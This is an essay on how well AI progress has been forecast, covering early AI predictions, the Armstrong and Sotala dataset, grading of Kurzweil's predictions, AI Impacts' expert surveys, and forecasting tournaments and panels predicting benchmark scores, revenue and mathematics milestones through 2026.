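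According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. A second boom in the early 1980s mostly concerned expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser is unsure whether he would have believed the early hype after less than 15 hours of study, but thinks that after more than 40 he would probably have shared Shannon's and Pierce's doubts.

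### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large attempt to replace famous quotations with data. It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, or the year of a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. If a forecast concerned somewhat weaker or stronger AI, he used its date unchanged.

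This coding matters for individual entries. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may mean much the same, but the midpoint rule can put their predictions 50 years apart. After AI Impacts recoded the data and cut it to 65 predictions, partly by removing duplicates and survey results, the median moved only from 2030 to between 2033 and 2037.

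Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions in their data, 34 (36%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They suggested a cynical explanation, which is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass her during her career.

A constant 20-year forecast can also be honest. If AI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, the median stays 20 years away until it arrives. Someone who believed this in 1957 would have seen a 13% chance of no human-level AI by 2015, so the long wait is some evidence against that belief, but not decisive. Most of the predictions in the collection were made within 20 years of one another, so they provide little evidence about whether the forecast distance stayed constant over half a century. The oldest predictions were unusually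 optimistic. All six from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version were below the median wait of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time.

Little evidence supports another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the theory were right, older people would also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

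Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and several others were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in aVersion of the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then compared people by field.

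| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts clearly differ. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more and perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

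Armstrong and Sotala also examined 15 predictions whose dates had passed, all of which had failed. The time between making a prediction and its predicted date was distributed much the same in this group as among predictions still open, which they took as a sign that recent forecasters were making the same errors. But the 15 failures don't show how often such predictions come true, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction had either failed or remained open. A 1980 prediction of 2040, for example, might prove exactly right but couldn't yet count as a success.

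The collection has other biases. MIRI researchers have pointed out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions. AI Impacts found that similar people gave dates roughly a decade later in surveys than in public statements. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the cleaned-up predictions to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

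### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, most of them about computers and their uses. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers graded 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 94%.

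Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements and rated about 24% true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false. They unanimously rejected five, all about lifelike virtual presence or touch. Some readers thought his picture of 2009 fitted 2019 quite well, which would mean that progress was half as fast as he predicted. If that pace held, his picture of 2019 would fit 2039.

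These percentages depend on how the graders divided the text. Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and said local roads would still be mostly conventional. The graders counted this as two predictions, so he could get credit for conventional local roads despite being wrong about intelligent ones. The prediction for 2019 that they rated most accurate was that the "human underclass" would still be an issue. Armstrong thought even a 30% success rate was much better than chance. That seems likely for such specific claims, but nobody had set a baseline. The grading does show that Kurzweil was a poor judge of his own record.

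### Does this record count against today's forecasts?

Simon was an insider who had helped write some of the programs he cited. Conversable Economist suggests that the people who know a field best may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties, and that could apply equally to the staff of an AI company in 2026. Armstrong and Sotala add that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, which almost never happens with dates for human-level AI. They also distinguish progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs new ideas, which is much harder to date. Many early forecasters assumed that the necessary ideas already existed.

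The opposite argument is that the old predictions are weak evidence, because most had no resolution criteria or probabilities. Open Philanthropy found that this defect is common in long-range forecasts. Writers also remember Simon's speech because its predictions failed, and seldom quote Shannon's caution. Simon, Minsky and their colleagues shared many assumptions, so their failed predictions are no more independent of each other than twenty correct benchmark forecasts from a single year.

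The early forecasters had no measured trend either. By the 1980s, chess programs had ratings that anyone could plot, and a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* recalls that Kurzweil predicted at that time that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998. He was off by one year. This is a single success picked out afterward, but Simon's prediction of the same milestone was off by 30 years.

A need for new ideas doesn't always mean a long wait. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that when a mathematical problem is very old, its age is some evidence that a solution isn't close, but Fermat's Last Theorem had been open for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

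On balance, the record provides little evidence against extending a measured trend by a year or two. It bears more on the assumption that a given point on the trend will bring human-level AI. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else. Today's forecasters measure progress far better than Simon could, but Kokotajlo, who requires a one-year time horizon for automated coding, and Lifland, who has required ten years, still rely largely on judgment.

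## How well have surveys of AI researchers dated future milestones?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the largest modern successor to Michie's 1972 poll, has collected more than 5,000 responses since 2016. Respondents estimate when AI will manage dozens of specific tasks and when it will match people at everything. AI has since done some of the tasks, so those forecasts can be compared with the actual dates.

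### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. It drew invitees from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has used six venues since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered each recipient $50, and 15% answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about AI risk would have less effect on who took part.

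Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how the survey turns answers into dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Half of them name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half get fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three pairs and average the curves:

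F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year t. The published median is the year in which the average, F, reaches 50%.

The year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50% isn't the same as the middle respondent's median. Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The pooled forecast is 50% by 2040, although neither researcher thinks the odds are even. Averaging the years would be worse, because a few people give enormous numbers. According to Adamczewski, respondents in 2023 gave a median of 20 years and a mean of 1,310 years until an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task.

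The table gives the pooled medians for two descriptions of human-level AI. In the first, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the second, they can do the same for every occupation.

| Edition | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth survey, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' report on it is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

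### Tasks that AI has since done

The survey asks when each individual task will be "feasible" for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. Early arrivals are therefore much easier to establish than late ones, because a successful system proves that the task is feasible, and may have been for up to a year, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it isn't.

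The medians below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, rounded to the nearest year.

| Task | 2016 median | What happened | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but received game data instead of video | Disputed |
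| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 | Late |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 | 3 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam that includes essays in 2023 | 3 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025, when the best student had scored 90 | 25 years early |

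Some of these verdicts could be challenged. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, and the essay task also required getting past plagiarism detectors. A stricter grader might also require the Putnam result to come from a live competition, though that would hardly change the size of the error.

The Putnam forecast stands out, but a task with a median of 2050 can only appear in a table like this if AI achieves it early. The other five are a fairer sample because their median years have come. AI achieved three of them by their median year and one late, and the fifth is disputed, which is about what reasonable medians would produce. Researchers in 2016 seem to have been too cautious about language, code and mathematics and too optimistic about robots, although six tasks are a small selection.

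The next forecast from the 2016 survey to come due is the automation of truck driving in 2027. Driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025, but under the survey's definition, machines must do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents did.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that the expected dates for 15 had moved later. This is partly due to the method. The 2022 survey still asked about tasks that AI might already have mastered, and the fitted curves start on the day of the survey. If the 2016 respondents had expected a task by 2020, its date could therefore only move later in the 2022 survey.

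Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Respondents in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of reaching each of two milestones by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch and fine-tuning a language model by itself. An AI agent wrote a C compiler in early 2026, and an agent that can do that can very probably build a payment site, so the payment site forecast looks a little late.

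### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The median forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT came out. Surveying researchers from more conferences doesn't explain the larger shift, because respondents from the two original conferences had much the same views in 2023 as everyone else.

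The shift is less strange as a share of the remaining time. The milestone was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, a cut of just over a third. The same cut would bring a task expected in 2030 forward by about two years, not far from the average shift of one year. Still, nobody's evidence about the 2050s can have changed as much as the headline forecast did. A reader who had planned around 2060 would have needed a new plan a year later, even though none of the forecast dates had arrived.

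The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to defend. The 2023 medians are 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do almost all of any occupation. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods, the median chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

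Several differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of such a job, they were likely to give a later date. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests that people may read "task" as something bounded and self-contained, and think that jobs involve more than such tasks. This would make the two answers consistent, but the 2047 date would then refer to something much weaker than human-level AI.

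Adamczewski found that the earlier date has been reported far more widely. He prefers to pool the answers to both questions and use the median respondent's probability instead of the mean, which gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from picking the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers and hides wide disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For the automation of all occupations by 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty.

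The form of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the wording alone doubled the estimated wait. All three editions from 2016 to 2023 show an effect in this direction. The effect doesn't cancel the shift since 2022, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for both groups combined in 2022.

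To judge whether researchers were right about 2047, an evaluator therefore has to choose which researchers' answer to grade. The first test is the 2023 survey's forecast of a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. If they don't, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, and the forecast for 2047 will remain unresolved.

### The forecasts for famous mathematics problems

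The clearest failure in the survey concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the median date for the task of solving a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the end of 2024.

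The 2023 respondents had been equally doubtful. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a problem of this kind.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answered the easier question of how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The top quartile of experts gave 81% and the bottom quartile 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Todd, who joined the panel that August, estimated a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

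These forecasts are easier to compare if one assumes that the chance is the same every year. If a forecaster gives a probability p over n years, her yearly chance is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

and her median is ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p)) × n years away.

| Forecast | Yearly chance | Implied median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median about 2054 | 2.3% | 2054 |
| Todd, 7% by the end of 2027 | 3.1% | About 2048 |
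| LEAP, bottom quartile, 30% by 2040 | 2.4% | About 2054 |
| LEAP, top quartile, 81% by 2040 | 10.5% | About 2031 |

Forecasters usually expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves, so this probably overstates the chance they gave for the first few years. But the pooled 2023 forecast for every task, with 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, had roughly this shape. On the same assumption, the researchers' median implies about a 7% chance by the end of 2027, the same as Todd's estimate. The most doubtful quarter of LEAP's experts also gave estimates close to the researchers', even though their question counted assistance as well as solutions.

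In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is probably the most famous of the seven problems. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

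The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. They had expected the milestone to take 30 years and it took less than two, a pace multiplier of more than 15. They also got the order wrong, because they had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it produced these proofs.

A strict judge could still say that the survey's milestone hasn't arrived, because Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* does quote him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but the judge could insist on a solution without human guidance. Waiting a few more years for one would reduce the survey's 28-year error only slightly. The LEAP question avoids this problem because it counts substantial assistance. A delay of a few years would matter more for a forecast that AI would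 win the prize money by 2027, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize.

Todd's 7% estimate has a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.7, and he calls it "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

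AI solved many mathematics problems within months and had already reached the top of the Putnam 25 years before the median forecast in the 2016 survey. These successes are not independent, but together they are stronger evidence than a single miss would be that researchers misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics in general.

### Why were the researchers so far off?

Few respondents have any practice in forecasting, and only 7.6% of those in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. They spend about 15 minutes on the survey, and each person dates four of 39 tasks and answers questions on several other subjects. Each is paid $50 regardless of accuracy, and nobody publishes their individual scores. Grace herself writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that readers should treat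 them as rough estimates.

Yet lack of practice and incentives can't be the whole explanation. Todd had published a long article on AI timelines, belonged to a forecasting panel and expected faster progress than most people. His estimate for mathematics was about as bad as the survey's, though he admits he rushed his forecasts for the panel.

The form of the question does not explain the error either. If naming years instead of probabilities halved the wait, as it did for every task in 2023, the median would move from 2054 to roughly 2039, which is still 13 years too late.

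Unrepresentative respondents are an even less likely cause. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part in the 2023 survey as the average person invited, and they tended to expect human-level AI sooner. Including more of them would make the forecast dates earlier, but they are only one group, and AI Impacts found few other large differences.

A better explanation is that people relied too much on past rates of progress. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. It can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

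The survey responses show a hint of the same problem. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that their field had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. Grace and colleagues also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance the field had covered in that time. At a constant rate, human-level performance would be a median of 19 years away, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly how long it would take for machines to be able to do every task. The similarity doesn't prove that respondents assumed a constant rate, but their forecasts would have been earlier if they had accounted for the acceleration they reported.

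For mathematics, Todd's doubt also came from expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and new ideas. Many mathematicians would have found this plausible in 2025. If most respondents made a similar assumption, surveying more people wouldn't have helped, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person.

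Forecasters can correct this kind of mistake if they learn of it in time. Todd says he had corrected both of his errors about trends by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. A survey respondent who predicts that AI will first be able to do a task in 2054 gets no such timely feedback, and may never be asked about that task again.

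## How well have tournaments and expert panels predicted benchmark scores?

Since 2021, participants in four forecasting exercises have predicted benchmark scores a few months to a few years ahead. They could soon see how they had done, and some could win money for accuracy. Their forecasts were far too low in 2022 and close to the actual scores in 2025, and several for 2026 have again been too low.

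### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in short videos and whether it could still classify images altered to fool it.

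| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 points in the first year, but it rose by 43.4, about 7.5 times as much. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while progress on altered images was slower than they had predicted.

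The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra mathematical text, and Google published the result on June 30, the day the forecast resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since 60 to 70 people shared $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $20 each per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and its forecast had no such limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026, so the group would also have thought that score very unlikely in 2022.

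Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other forecasters'. The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing advances would already give 74.2%.

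Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. This often-repeated ranking is based on only two benchmarks. The tournament's questions were about 2024, so in 2023 Steinhardt had to grade its participants against Metaculus' latest forecast instead of the real scores.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members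 of the combined groups debated and forecast again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its assessment, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those concerned AI achievements. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts.

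| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. The outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. But they still surprised both groups, the superforecasters more, because the chance of all four couldn't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

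Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better in the first stage, around July 2022, because they had heard in time about Minerva, which had just scored 50% on MATH. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was only 55% at that stage. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage, around October.

The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Because the experts expected more progress in both fields, their greater accuracy about AI doesn't by itself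 show that they were better forecasters.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals didn't beat a forecast of "no change" or trend extrapolation over the whole question set, but "no change" would have been far off on MATH.

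### A better year: the AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, opened its survey of AI forecasts for 2025 on November 30, 2024, and closed it on January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. OpenAI announced o3, its new reasoning model, midway through this period. Epoch AI analyzed the results for the 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts.

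| Benchmark | Record at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | No new record | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | No new record | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too low on four benchmarks, though only very slightly on two of them, and too high on one. This is a good record for a year in which the score on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, almost tripled.

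The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because two errors partly canceled out. The median among people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered afterward was about 10% above it. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI's tests, while the result came from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower scores. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%.

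About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. On revenue, only 58% did.

The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Even Cotra, who finished third in the survey, forecast only about $17 billion. The starting figure given in the survey, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion.

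The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's starting figure, which was outdated. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure, and ended up 1.9 times the forecast. Underestimated growth explains a factor of 1.4 and the outdated figure another factor of 1.36, so the two contributed about equally if respondents multiplied the number they were shown. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth, because many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year.

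Respondents did worse on other questions about AI's effects. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice much help in making such weapons. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

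### Does short-run accuracy favor anyone's view of the long run?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. If the people who predicted benchmarks best also agreed about the more distant future, others could adopt their view.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent relation between accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, with all correlations close to zero. Because the resolved questions covered several subjects, accuracy about AI could still be linked to views on AI risk, but nobody has found such a link in these data.

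The AI Digest survey is a more direct test because its benchmark questions were all about AI. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their average score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. This difference is negligible given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it isn't statistically significant.

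People with short timelines made higher benchmark forecasts, which helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. Staff of the AI Futures Project showed both effects. In the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 people on the leaderboard, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. All three did particularly well on Cybench. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they had expected faster progress. These rankings are good, but the project names only the staff members who agreed to share their forecasts. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions.

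Lifland also noted that the respondents' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030 and that they had been about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. The qualifier is warranted because respondents who expected a later date predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would suggest that AI is on track for the later date.

### Forecasts for 2026

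The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has made some of the largest errors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial panel of 339 experts, including highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. The panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey, about three times as long as respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

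In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on **FrontierMath**'s three main tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the best score at the end of 2025 was already higher than most forecasts for a year later.

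The benchmark also changed during that time. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three main tiers and removed five, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If many of these problems had wrong answers, a score of 94% may have been impossible on the original version. Part of the rise since 2025 may therefore come from the corrections, but probably not enough to make a forecast of 75% for 2030 accurate.

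**LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard)** is a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the median forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't explain the difference.

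A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 14% forecast amounted to about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The forecast was probably too low, but a five-year error in the date exaggerates how much the experts misjudged AI's programming ability.

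**Time horizons.** In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Until then, the longest had been 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast and was slightly below the other two. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

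The median expert predicted growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year. That is 1.18 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, as in METR's original estimate. If the panelists had used the 131-day doubling time in METR's data since 2023, they would have forecast 5.8 hours. The trend since 2024 would have given almost 11 hours.

Superforecasters on the panel also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd.

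These comparisons make the panel look worse than a full grading would, because forecasts that are too high can't be proven wrong until December 31. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

The AI Digest survey on 2026 has the same problem. It closed on January 25 and covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, but its results aren't due until the end of December. Outcomes so far suggest that revenue may again far exceed a cautious extrapolation. By July, revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was more than three times the 2025 total for three companies.

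One of the survey's benchmark questions is about FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier. A play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, copies the question. In spring 2026 its traders gave a 43% chance to a score above 70% and a 27% chance to one below 60%. In June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven. The market's rules already allowed scores on a revised version of comparable difficulty to count, so the revision needn't cause the kind of dispute that has troubled other milestones.

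### Forecasting when AI will beat forecasters

LEAP's organizers also asked when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. This time, superforecasters expected the fastest progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public.

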